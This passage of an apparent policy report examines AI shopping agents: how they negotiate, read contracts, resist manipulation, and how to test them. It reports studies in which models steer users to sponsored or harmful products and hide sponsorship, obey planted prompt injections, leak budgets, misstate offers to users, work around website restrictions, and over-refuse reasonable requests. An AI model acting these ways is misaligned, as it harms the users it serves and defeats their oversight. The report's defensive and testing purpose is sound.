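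Agents with friendly, empathetic instructions reached more deals and earned more points overall, but in the contract negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than colder agents. Forceful agents got more out of each deal but failed to agree more often. Avoiding failure may be less important to a shopper than it was in the competition, because a storage customer whose agent fails to get a discount can usually still buy the plan on its standard terms. Some firmness therefore carries little risk for the shopper. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal.

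The competition's overall winner worked through its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before making an offer. A consumer's agent could prepare the same way, but it would lack the points that measured how good a contract was in the competition. A storage customer's agent, for example, would not be told how much a later cancellation deadline is worth.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied sellers who know more than their customers, as a mechanic knows more about a car than its owner does. GPT-5.1 agents played both roles. The customer had either a small or a big problem, and only the seller knew which. A cheap treatment fixed small problems, and an expensive one fixed both. Without further rules, a seller could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

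Sellers instructed to maximise their own income planned to cheat buyers almost every time, and so did sellers with no stated goal. In markets that lasted 16 rounds, the buyers' agents stayed out at first but entered once prices had fallen, largely ignoring the seller's incentive to cheat. In one version with self-interested sellers, buyers could recognise a seller who had cheated them before, but the four buyers still earned an average of only $55 in total, compared with the $102 they could have had by not buying at all.

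Letting buyers verify which treatment they had received brought no consistent improvement. In single-round markets, a liability rule that obliged sellers to fix the problem worked much better, and every buyer took part. The rule guaranteed part of this improvement by making inadequate treatment impossible, but sellers still overcharged when they could.

A clause is easier to inspect than a mechanic's work because the agent can read it. But the agent may not know how the seller profits from the clause, and a low price can distract it from this in the same way. The liability result also strengthens the case for laws that void harmful terms, such as Germany's limit on renewals.

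### Trading a discount for a worse clause

Suppose the storage plan costs $10 a month and renews for another year unless the customer cancels at least seven days before the renewal date. The seller's agent offers to cut the price to $9 if the customer accepts a 60-day deadline instead. Having to decide two months ahead raises the customer's chance of paying for a year they don't want from 5% to 20%.

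| | Original plan | Seller's offer |
|---|---|---|
| First year's price | $120 | $108 |
| Chance of an unwanted year | 5% | 20% |
| Expected cost of the unwanted year | $6 | $21.60 |
| Total expected cost | $126 | $129.60 |

The agent would report a 10% discount, but on average the user would be $3.60 worse off. The offer is worth taking only if the chance of an unwanted year is below about 17%.

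The consumer's agent has to guess the chance that its customer will miss a 60-day deadline, while the company can look up how many customers do. An unwanted year is worth nothing to the customer and nearly the full fee to the company, so the swap mostly moves money from one to the other. The company's offer therefore suggests that it expects to gain at a typical customer's expense. In the EU, the new deadline might also count as individually negotiated and so be exempt from review for unfair terms.

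A cautious agent could wait to bargain over price until the seller has confirmed that the other terms will stay the same. If the seller's agent insists on negotiating price and terms together, the consumer's agent should either put a money value on every changed clause before replying or ask the user.

### Defences for the consumer's agent

The checkout program that holds an order while it looks for refused terms can also check the result of the bargaining. Before the agent accepts, the program should confirm that:

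- the total for the whole contract period, including fees, is within the budget
- the price is no higher than the seller's public price
- the final contract matches the version the agent reviewed, apart from changes it requested.

The first two checks would have caught every budget breach and every payment above retail that Zhu and colleagues recorded. Liang and Xu recommend a similar automatic profit check for businesses that use weaker models, and think stronger models need lighter monitoring. Comparing two numbers takes almost no effort, so a consumer has little reason to drop the checks when the model improves.

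The safest way to keep the budget secret is to withhold it from the negotiating model. That model could receive a target instead, such as $9 a month based on rival offers, while the checking program holds the real limit of $12. This might also reduce early settlement, since the agent would no longer have $12 in its instructions as an acceptable price. However, if the agent could check one price after another with the program, the seller could find the limit by raising its offer in small steps. The program should therefore check only a final offer. Low targets also have a drawback, because the weaker models were most likely to get stuck when their budgets were low.

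A stopping rule set in advance deals with those deadlocks. The agent might exchange at most eight messages, then choose between the best offer so far, the seller's standard contract and a rival seller. This limit leaves some room, as the agents in the wholesale experiment needed about three rounds on average. Liang and Xu also suggest rules for passing a stalled negotiation to a person. The agent should keep its message limit as secret as its budget, because a seller who knows the next message is the last can make a poor final offer and expect the agent to take it.

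Because agents are biased towards first offers, an agent should also collect offers from several sellers before accepting one. Three or four well-chosen companies may be better than a hundred, given the results with longer lists. The agent can then show its user the rival offers next to the price it negotiated, so that someone with a weak agent has at least a chance of noticing a bad price.

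## Steering of the agent by its provider or the seller

An agent can read every clause correctly and still choose badly for its user if its provider or a seller has influenced the choice. The provider may earn more from one seller than from another, or a seller may design its pages and contracts to mislead software.

### How a provider can profit from a worse deal

Suppose a user sets a limit of $12 a month for photo storage, and two companies offer the same service. One charges $12 a month and pays the agent's provider a 10% commission, while the other charges $10 and pays no commission. If the agent picks the first, the provider earns $14.40 over the year and the user pays $24 more. A budget check wouldn't catch the problem because the price is within the user's limit.

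A marketplace's agent can also favour the marketplace's own brand without any payment from another company, or a seller can pay for the agent to see its offer first. The agents in Magentic Marketplace strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so an early position might be enough to steer the agent even if the provider never tells it to prefer any seller.

In *Agentic AI and consumers*, published in March 2026, the CMA describes steering as the risk that the agent is not a "faithful servant". It expects steering to become harder to see as agents adapt to each user. For its example of a personal shopping and finance agent, it lists risks including hidden incentives, biased recommendations and undisclosed limits on which services the agent searches. Users could also find it hard to leave an agent that steers them if they can't take their preferences and the agent's memory of them to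 another provider. The CMA reports no measurements of how often this happens. It says that an agent that steers or misleads consumers against their economic interests is probably breaking existing UK law.

Retailers have a clear motive to run their own assistants. Walmart's chief executive said in April 2026 that shoppers who used the company's assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't (Owens and Law, 2026, *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*). This is weak evidence of steering, because people planning a big shop may be more likely to ask for help.

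The provider's own terms of use can add to the conflict. They might allow the provider to take commissions, change how the agent ranks sellers or exclude liability for a bad purchase. The provider's agent is a poor choice to review these terms because the provider both wrote them and controls the agent. A user could ask another company's agent to read them and check who pays if the provider's agent ignores its instructions. The CMA lists clear liability for this among its suggested safeguards.

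### Experiments with sponsored products

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. Each model had to recommend one of two flights that differed mainly in price. One cost nearly twice as much as the other, and its airline paid the assistant's owner a commission. The instructions suggested giving priority to sponsoring airlines but left the model free to choose the cheaper flight.

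Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The averages for five of them were:

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often when details in the request suggested a well-off customer, at 64% of the time on average, compared with 49% for a disadvantaged one. Well-off customers may mind the extra cost less, but they get no benefit from paying it.

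Other tests in the study are closer to what a buying agent does. When the user asked to buy from a particular company, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative about nine times in ten. The models rarely lied about a product's features, but some described the sponsored option more favourably or left out an unfavourable price. GPT-5.1 recommended a harmful sponsored service, such as a predatory loan, in 71% of trials.

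Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight less often than the other models in the table, but in the disclosure test it failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time. A developer who checks only which product an agent chooses would miss this omission.

Because the instructions encouraged favouritism, these percentages measure how readily a model favours its owner's commercial interests when encouraged to, not how often the shopping agents on sale today steer their users. But a provider that wanted to steer users could write firmer instructions, which users would not normally see.

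AI assistants can easily steer people toward sponsored products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 participants each chose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the assistant tried to persuade them, participants chose a sponsored book nearly three times as often as they did with the search engine. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, their quality can't explain the difference.

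Steering can begin before the agent recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shopping to test how an agent can influence users through the questions it chooses to ask. For example, an agent shopping for a storage plan could ask how much space its user needs but never whether they want a plan that renews. It could then truthfully say that a sponsored plan that renews met every requirement the user had given.

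A user can counter some of this steering with a short instruction. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four of the flight experiments on twelve models and added a request for a comparison table, about 30 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). The request removed the preference for sponsored flights in every model, but it did not work for harmful sponsored products. A comparison table makes a doubled price easy to see, but it exposes bad renewal or arbitration terms only if it has columns for them. It also helps less when the agent buys without anyone reading the table.

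### Pages and text that mislead agents

Sellers can influence even an agent that has no conflict of interest. They can, for example, use dark patterns, which are page designs that push users towards choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for extra insurance. On a storage company's checkout page, a preselected yearly plan could commit the user to a renewal clause that the agent had read and meant to avoid.

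*DECEPTICON* (2025) compares agents with 200 people on the same tasks, some on artificial pages and others on pages taken from real websites. The dark patterns worked on people in 31% of the artificial tasks and 33% of the real ones, and on agents in more than 70% of each. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) also found agents vulnerable in tests with 16 dark patterns.

Larger models and models that reasoned more were easier to mislead in *DECEPTICON*, whereas in bargaining, stronger models made fewer costly mistakes. This may be because a capable agent is better at completing every step a page presents, including the unwanted ones. A user therefore can't assume that paying for a better model will solve the problem.

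The percentages are an uncertain measure of the gap between people and agents. *SusBench* (2025), a similar test on shopping sites, warns that its human participants were young, well educated, experienced at shopping online, and aware that they were in a laboratory. Other people might fall for more of the designs.

Some persuasion is aimed at software. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that deliver advertisements through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect an AI model to outside tools and data. Related research measures how the framing of a tool's description affects whether a model selects it. A seller might likewise add claims to a product description that few people would read, so false claims could go unnoticed.

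A seller with a separate checkout for agents could also use it to mislead them about the contract. The seller might give agents a summary with the words "cancel any time" and include the 60-day deadline only on the page for human visitors.

Prompt injection is the most direct form of manipulation. Someone places text in a product page, review or contract so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The text might tell the agent to choose a certain seller or leave a clause out of its report. OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first on its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models.

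Models vary widely in their vulnerability to manipulation. In the simulated markets of Bansal and colleagues, when GPT-4o represented customers, strong prompt injections diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every type of manipulation in the same test. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, and a model that resists a fixed set of attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

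### Reading a contract without obeying it

The basic defence is for the agent to treat everything a seller writes, including the contract, as data about what the seller wants, and to take instructions only from the user's mandate.

Writing this rule into the agent's instructions helps but is not enough, because a language model receives the instructions and the contract as one stream of text and may confuse them. A safer design divides the work:

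1. One model reads the contract. It has no access to the payment card, the user's messages or the mandate.
2. It fills in a form with fixed fields, such as whether the contract renews, the last day to cancel and the sentence that supports each answer.
3. An ordinary program checks that the quoted sentences appear in the contract and that each answer has the right format.
4. A second part of the agent compares the form with the mandate and decides whether to buy. It never sees the contract itself.

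The first model cannot pay another seller, even if planted text instructs it to. But the text could still cause it to wrongly enter "no renewal", which is a valid answer on the form. Having a second model fill in the form independently would catch some of these errors, though the same text may mislead both models.

Contracts also contain legitimate instructions, such as "send notice of cancellation to this address". An agent that ignored them all would fail to cancel properly. The agent should record such an instruction as a condition of the contract and act on it only if the user wants to cancel.

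A separate program can check whether a seller shows agents different terms from those it shows people by opening the terms as an ordinary visitor would and comparing them with the agent's copy. It should compare both the visible text and the underlying code, which may contain passages that people can't see. Any difference in the terms on price, renewal, cancellation or disputes should pause the purchase until the user has looked at it.

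This check will produce false alarms. Sellers have good reasons to show different terms in different countries, and they may publish a new version between the two visits. The program can reduce false alarms by using the same location and language and fetching both copies within a few seconds. A shop that blocks automated visitors may also block the comparison, and the user would then have to open the page. The check also misses a misleading page that the seller shows to everybody, because the two copies will match.

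The checkout program that enforces the budget and the refuse list can also counter dark patterns by rejecting any extra product, longer contract or preselected option that the user didn't request. Human approval adds some protection, but people also fell for about a third of the designs in *DECEPTICON*. The approval screen should therefore come from the agent's provider, since the seller's own page may repeat the trap, and it should list every commitment in the order.

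### Disclosing payments

None of these technical checks protects against a disloyal provider, because the provider controls the checks as well as the agent. The CMA suggests that providers train agents to disclose their limitations, incentives and affiliations. Wu and colleagues point out that the US Federal Trade Commission already treats a seemingly objective ranking as potentially deceptive if payments secretly affect it.

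Models often failed to mention sponsorship in experiments, so disclosure shouldn't depend on the text a model generates. The payment system records which sellers pay commission and could add the notice automatically. A useful notice would state the commission and the best alternative: "We earn $14.40 if you choose this plan. A similar plan costs $24 less."

Providers have a commercial reason to label advertisements less clearly. An advertisement inside an answer may read more smoothly without a label and feel intrusive with one, according to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a collection of tests on how people judge such advertisements. Providers can avoid some of this problem by placing the advertisement outside the answer. That is not possible when an agent acts alone, because it makes the purchase instead of showing the consumer an answer.

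Even a clear notice relies on the user to read it and act on it. Someone who sees the same notice before every order will soon stop reading it, much as people stopped reading contracts.

### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would go further and require the provider to put the user's interests before its own. Human agents such as lawyers and estate agents have long had duties of this kind. Owens and Law, who work at the US advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, want to extend them to AI agents. In their example, an estate agent can't represent both a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest. Under such a duty, an AI travel agent would have to book the flight that best met the user's criteria, even if another airline paid a larger commission.

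The case for the duty is strongest when the agent acts alone. A user who receives biased advice can still compare prices, but one who has delegated the purchase may never see the alternatives. The duty would fall on the provider and also cover steering that a list of banned practices might miss, such as failing to ask about renewal.

One objection is that loyalty is too hard to define or build into a system that its own developers don't fully understand. Owens and Law reply that a company that can't make its agent act in good faith has a reason not to release it. That is a good answer for an agent with access to someone's savings, but if "good faith" means never making a mistake, it would also rule out loyal agents that sometimes get things wrong. Human advisers can give bad advice without being disloyal. A workable rule could be based on whether the agent would have made the same choice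 if no seller had paid its provider, which a tester can check by changing the payments and repeating the task.

The objection about cost is stronger. Commissions let companies offer agents for free, and a strict duty might force them to charge users or leave the market. In the storage example, a user could pay the provider $15 a year for a loyal agent and still be $9 better off than with the steered one. The provider would also earn slightly more. But a user whose free agent would have chosen the cheaper plan anyway would pay the $15 without getting any benefit.

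People who can't afford the fee might lose the most. The CMA thinks agents could particularly help consumers who find it hard to compare offers and switch, including vulnerable consumers. It also argues that sweeping regulation could hold back innovation. Neither the CMA nor Owens and Law estimate what a duty of loyalty would cost.

A duty of loyalty need not ban every payment from sellers. If all sellers paid the provider the same flat fee per order, the provider would have no financial reason to steer the agent toward any one of them, though it would still gain from each purchase. Busch argues for rules that depend on how autonomous the agent is and who owns it. A shop's assistant that only recommends products might need just a clear label, while an independent agent that spends money on its own would owe full loyalty. The EU proposal's rule on conflicts of interest is a similar compromise,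 since it allows commissions but requires the agent to stop and ask the user.

### The gap in EU law

European law on deceptive design assumes that the target is a person. It protects consumers from dark patterns, but Busch's paper of July 2026 found "no equivalent protection for the agents acting on their behalf". A pre-ticked box is a problem under these rules because a person might overlook it. It is less clear how the rules apply to a sentence that no person can see and that misleads only software. *Custobots and consumer law* (Malloch and Rust, 2026) raises a similar doubt about the "average consumer" test in UK law.

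The EU's Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces only on online platforms. Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act proposal would extend a similar ban to every business with an online interface. The proposal would also blacklist some designs, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation. But the general ban covers interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", as quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Because an agent is not a consumer, the ban may not cover interfaces that manipulate agents.

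A court could still apply Article 10 to a deceived agent. The article also prohibits designs that "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers", and a person whose agent buys the wrong plan has spent money they would otherwise have kept. William Fry, writing for Legal 500, reads the proposal as based on the idea that an agent acts for the consumer. On that view, deceiving the agent also deceives its user. A seller would answer that the ban concerns how people behave in front of a screen, so it does not apply when no person was looking at one.

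The proposal deals more directly with disloyal providers. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of experts' first reactions, Busch says the new rules close gaps left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, including on AI shopping agents. That is a fair description of the duties on providers, but it is unclear how far Article 10 restrains a seller that manipulates somebody else's agent. The Parliament and the Council could settle this by adding "or automated systems acting for them" after "consumers". Under the timetable cited in *Digitalregeln*, the proposed Act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

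## Testing an agent before relying on it

A consumer can't judge an agent from a few purchases, because a bad renewal clause in the photo-storage contract would cost nothing for a year. A developer, consumer organisation or regulator can run the agent through hundreds of trial purchases first and calculate what its mistakes would have cost. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses to test agents before deployment and check them regularly afterwards, even if another company supplied the agent. It leaves the design of the tests to the businesses.

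### Existing benchmarks

No published benchmark appears to test whether a consumer's agent finds an unfair clause and then acts on it. According to *AgenticShop* (2026), existing shopping benchmarks test only finding products or navigating set platforms. One of the newer benchmarks, *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026), has 662 tasks in which the agent must discover some of the shopper's requirements by checking a profile or asking. The best of seven models got 57.1% right, but the benchmark grades the choice of product rather than the contract.

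Two other benchmarks cover part of the problem. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) presents one that tests shops instead of agents. It checks whether a shop's own pages are precise enough to show that an offer meets a mandate, such as a limit on the total price and a right to a refund. The four large merchants that received the full assessment each left either the total or a refund term unclear.

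*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests how agents negotiate refunds, bills, rents and sales for a user. A negotiation counts as a success only if the agent reaches the right outcome without exceeding its authority or revealing secrets. Success rates for 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranged from 6% to 75%. The benchmark doesn't score contract clauses, and it leaves out the strongest commercial models.

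Consumer organisations may fill some of the gap. Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, plans to try out benchmarks for an agent's duty of loyalty.

### Building the set of contracts

A tester could build the set in six steps:

1. Collect complete contracts, including linked pages, from the sectors and countries where the agent will work. Keep the natural base rate of unfair clauses.
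2. Have two lawyers from the relevant country label every clause independently, and measure how often they disagree.
3. Add pairs of contracts that differ in one clause.
4. Add reworded versions of known unfair clauses.
5. Add contracts that don't contain the answer to a question in the mandate.
6. Keep most of the set away from the agent's developers.

Simple agreement between the lawyers can be misleading. Suppose each flags 50 of the same 1,000 clauses, but only 30 of their flags match. They agree on 96% of the clauses, mainly because most clauses are harmless. Two people who each flagged 5% at random would already agree on 90.5%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

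kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa for the two lawyers' labels is (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If one lawyer's labels were the answer key, the other would score 60% on both precision and recall. An agent with the same score could therefore be as good as a lawyer. The 40 clauses on which the lawyers disagree belong in a separate group, where the best answer may be to tell the user that the law is uncertain.

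Testers can check whether a clause affects the agent's decision by giving it two contracts that differ only in that clause. One version of the storage contract might let customers cancel until seven days before renewal, and the other until 60 days before. If the mandate rules out cancellation deadlines more than 30 days before renewal, the agent should accept the first and refuse the second. An agent that refuses both may be reacting to the word "renewal" rather than the deadline. Liu tested sellers' tactics in a similar way, running each negotiation in seven versions. Prompt injection in the seller's messages raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points, while false urgency made almost no difference.

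Testers can catch agents that rely on familiar phrases by rewording exploitative clauses. For example, "We may change the price at our sole discretion" could become "You pay the price shown on our website on the day we bill you." A lawyer should confirm that the new version has the same effect. The test set also needs harmless clauses that contain suspicious phrases. The tester should report precision on these added contracts separately, since exploitative terms are unusually common in them.

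The fifth step reflects what agents find on real websites. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe a resort's page that gave a nightly rate including a mandatory charge but didn't mention tax. An agent with a fixed budget could read the whole page and still not know whether the room was within budget. The right response is to ask the user or look elsewhere, and an agent that guesses should fail the test even if it guesses correctly.

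### Running the whole agent

The clause detector is only one part of the agent, so each trial should run from the mandate to the final report, using a copy of a shop and a test payment card. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude models worked around restrictions on real websites in evaluations and internal use.

The tester saves every page, message and payment, and then checks five things:

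| What the agent should do | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Act on what it found | Compare the clauses it flagged with the contract it accepted |
| Keep to the budget | Add up the cost of the whole contract, including fees |
| Keep the budget secret | Set an unusual limit, such as $12.37, and search its messages to the seller for that number |
| Refuse when told to | Include purchases where every offer breaks the mandate |
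| Report truthfully | Compare its report to the user with the saved contract |

The search for $12.37 can produce false positives, because an agent may legitimately offer that price. Liu counts a disclosure only when the number appears in the same sentence as words about a limit. This misses hints and paraphrases, so another model could also read the conversation and estimate the budget, as in Alavi and Nozari's experiment.

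Users also change their minds. In 30% of Liu's situations, the user tightened the limit during the negotiation, and 13% of the deals that followed met the old limit but not the new one. Some agents also misinformed their users by asking them to approve an amount that the other side hadn't offered. One model did this in up to 27% of negotiations, and the others did it in at most 7%.

An agent could pass many of these checks by refusing everything. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, therefore included tasks in which refusal was the only possible mistake. Three of the 13 models they tested failed more than half the time, mostly because they refused reasonable requests. A test of a buying agent needs plenty of ordinary contracts that the agent should accept.

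### What to measure

Five measures cover the main ways an agent can fail its user:

- **Money lost to missed clauses:** the total expected cost of the harmful clauses the agent missed
- **Good contracts refused:** the share of acceptable contracts that the agent turned down, and what the user paid for the alternative
- **Budget breaches:** how often the agent exceeded the limit, and by how much
- **Steering:** how often the agent's choice changes when a different seller pays the commission
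- **Bargaining result:** the share of the possible gain that the agent won against weak, medium and strong seller's agents.

If an agent misses ten renewal clauses with an expected cost of $18 each, consumers lose $180. If it refuses 20 good storage plans and chooses rivals that cost $12 more each, they lose $240. The tester should report the largest single loss as well as the total, because a total of $1,000 could mean losing $1 on each of 1,000 contracts or $1,000 on one, which are very different outcomes.

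To measure how much commissions steer an agent's choices, the tester runs each purchase twice under identical conditions and a third time with the commission moved to another seller. The identical runs are necessary because agents sometimes change their choice for no visible reason. If the choice changes in 6% of identical runs and 20% of runs with the commission moved, the commission probably accounts for about 14 of those 20 percentage points. An outside tester needs the provider's cooperation because the provider controls the commissions.

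The bargaining result is easy to calculate when the tester sets both sides' limits:

share of the gain = (user's limit − price paid) ÷ (user's limit − seller's minimum)

If the storage customer would pay up to $12 a month, the company would accept as little as $8, and they agree on $11, the agent has won $1 of the possible $4 gain, or a quarter. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* applied this measure to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When buying, the models nearly always reached a deal but won almost none of the possible gain.

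Microsoft also scored how carefully the agents negotiated. GPT-4.1 was careless and got a poor price in 95% of purchases. The other three negotiated diligently but still got a poor price in roughly 90%. A developer might correct carelessness with better instructions, though such instructions barely helped GPT-4.1. All four agents faced the same seller model, so their results are comparable but don't show how they would do against a stronger seller. Testing every combination of buyer and seller, as Zhu and colleagues did, shows how each buyer does against different sellers.

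A single average of these measures would hide serious failures, as four of the models in Liu's test show:

| Model | Successful negotiations | Broke the user's limit | Revealed the limit | Obeyed a prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 1% | 2% | 25% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 40% | 1% | 48% | 49% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 25% | 6% | 32% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7% | 26% | 2% | 15% |

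The best model overall was five times as likely as Gemma-4-E2B to obey an injected instruction. The worst model overall kept the limit secret as often as the best, but exceeded it in a quarter of negotiations. The share of negotiations that end in a deal can't replace these measures, because 48% of deals in the test involved at least one breach.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps its measures separate for agents in finance and recommends setting a minimum result before the test begins. A developer who sets the minimum afterwards will be tempted to choose one the agent has already reached.

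### How many trials are enough

An agent that makes no mistakes in a test may still make them in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% failure rate and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 trials without a failure support, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Over a million purchases, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 failures.

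Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that don't appear in a trial. As *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains, the upper limit on a side effect's rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of patients, and readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Likewise, testers won't find leaked budgets if they never search the agent's messages.

Each failure raises the number of trials needed:

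| Failures observed | Trials needed to support a rate below 1% | Trials needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

These numbers are valid only if the trials are independent. Running an agent 30 times on each of ten contracts produces 300 results but covers only ten contracts. Liu's main test had 1,435 negotiations based on 205 situations, and he treated each situation's seven versions as a group when calculating uncertainty. If there were no failures, treating all 1,435 negotiations as independent would suggest a failure rate below 0.2%, while counting the 205 situations would support only a rate below 1.5%.

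Testing an agent on rare clauses requires many contracts. Lippi and colleagues found 44 suspect arbitration clauses in 50 platform contracts, so a tester would need about 340 similar contracts to collect 300 such clauses. The added pairs and reworded clauses can supply more examples, but they are less useful for estimating how often the agent will fail in practice.

Repeated runs are useful because an agent can respond differently to the same contract. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this variation with ten runs on each of 500 tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates the average success rate from the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds every time. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs on average might have the same 10% chance of failing on every contract, in which case it would get only about 35% of contracts right ten times in a row. Another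 agent with the same average might always fail on the same tenth of contracts and get the rest right every time. The second agent is easier to make safe, because its developer can identify the contracts it fails on and have the agent ask the user about them.

### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to a particular version of the agent and to the sellers it faced. A newer model may do worse. In Li and Shi's test, Qwen3-32B was among the models that refused selectively, while the later Qwen3.5-27B refused too much. A new model on the seller's side can also change the result.

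Adding a safeguard is also a reason to retest an agent. When Liu gave one model instructions designed to make it more loyal, breaches fell, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell, from 59% to 26%. A program that checked the model's binding decisions stopped nearly all unauthorised deals but did not stop the model from leaking information.

Small changes in an agent's failure rate are hard to detect. If an update doubles the rate from 2% to 4%, a tester needs about 1,100 separate trials of each version for an 80% chance of noticing. Running both versions on the same contracts usually requires fewer trials, because the tester can compare the results contract by contract. Between full tests, a developer can rerun a smaller, fixed set of contracts every week to catch large changes.

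### How much the user's approval adds

Many agents ask the user to approve an order, and the user could catch mistakes that the test missed. But people who see too many requests stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

The best recent evidence comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

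The study supported Anthropic's decision to replace most approval requests with that check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and shoppers spending their own money may be more careful. But a programmer can spot a dangerous command fairly easily, while a 60-day cancellation deadline may look harmless to a shopper. If shoppers caught 13.6% of bad clauses and an agent proposed one in 5% of orders, they would still accept one in 4.3% of orders.

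Human approval also has some benefits. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people who supervised an agent fell for manipulative designs less often in 14 of 16 tasks than people who worked alone. But they noticed fewer of the designs, partly because they were busy following the agent's actions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of its proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected plans for many reasons, but the difference suggests that people give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

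A developer can test the approval step in the same way as the rest of the agent. Volunteers approve a series of ordinary orders, one of which contains a clause they had said they would refuse. The share who reject that order shows how much protection the approval screen provides. The developer can then try a version that puts the unwanted clause at the top, or one that asks for approval only when an order contains such a clause.

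## Undoing a bad agreement and allocating the loss

Some harmful terms will get past both the agent and the user who approves the order. The user can often still escape such a term or recover the money, but some deadlines are short.

| Step | EU | UK | Nearest US equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the record | Consumer Rights Directive: seller must confirm the contract in a lasting form, such as an email | Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013: same duty | UETA: if the seller stops the customer saving a record, it can't enforce that record against them |
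| Cancel | Consumer Rights Directive: 14 days, plus up to 12 months if the seller didn't explain the right | 2013 Regulations: same periods | No general right for online purchases |
| Challenge the term | 1993 directive: no deadline for a ruling that a term is unfair, national deadlines for refunds | Consumer Rights Act 2015: usually six years to reclaim money in England and Wales | Unconscionability: deadlines vary by state |
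| Dispute the payment | Payment Services Directive: 13 months if unauthorised, eight weeks if unexpectedly high | Payment Services Regulations 2017: same periods | Fair Credit Billing Act: 60 days from the credit card statement |
| Claim against the agent's provider | Digital Content Directive and contract law: national deadlines | Consumer Rights Act and contract law: usually six years in England and Wales | State contract and consumer law: deadlines vary |
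| Complain | National authority, or a dispute body that must allow at least a year after the complaint to the business | CMA: no fixed deadline. Financial Ombudsman: six months from the firm's final response | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or state attorney general: no fixed deadline |

### Saving the record and cancelling

The record should include the terms as the agent saw them, the order page, the mandate, the user's approval and any messages to the seller, all dated. The seller's confirmation email contains only part of this, and the seller may since have replaced the terms on its website. Muse keeps an audit trail of its actions, according to Gear Live (2026). But the provider holds that trail, and the user may later have a claim against the provider, so users should keep their own copy. A user in the EU or UK can also request their personal data from the provider, which normally has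 a month to reply.

The 14 days start when the parties make the contract for a service such as the photo plan, or on delivery for goods. The customer doesn't have to give a reason, but pays for the days of storage already used if they asked for the service to start at once. Since June 2026, EU sellers have also had to provide an online withdrawal function, which should be easy for an agent to use. The right to withdraw doesn't cover hotel bookings, flights or car hire for fixed dates, although agents place their largest orders in travel.

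An agent can use the 14-day cooling-off period to read the contract again. If a stronger model reviewed the photo plan on the second day and found the renewal clause, cancelling would cost the user less than a dollar. A user who discovers the clause a year later has normally lost this right to cancel. The UK's new subscription rules will add another cooling-off period after certain renewals. Cochrane expects them to start in January 2027 (*Direct consumer enforcement*, 2026), earlier than the spring date in the CMA's guide.

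American online shoppers who want to undo a purchase depend mostly on the seller's policy and state law. Some also get protection from their digital wallet. Muse purchases through Link come with free returns and coverage for lost or damaged items, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe-powered checkout*. These protections would help with a broken lamp, but probably not with a storage plan that has renewed.

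### Disputing the payment

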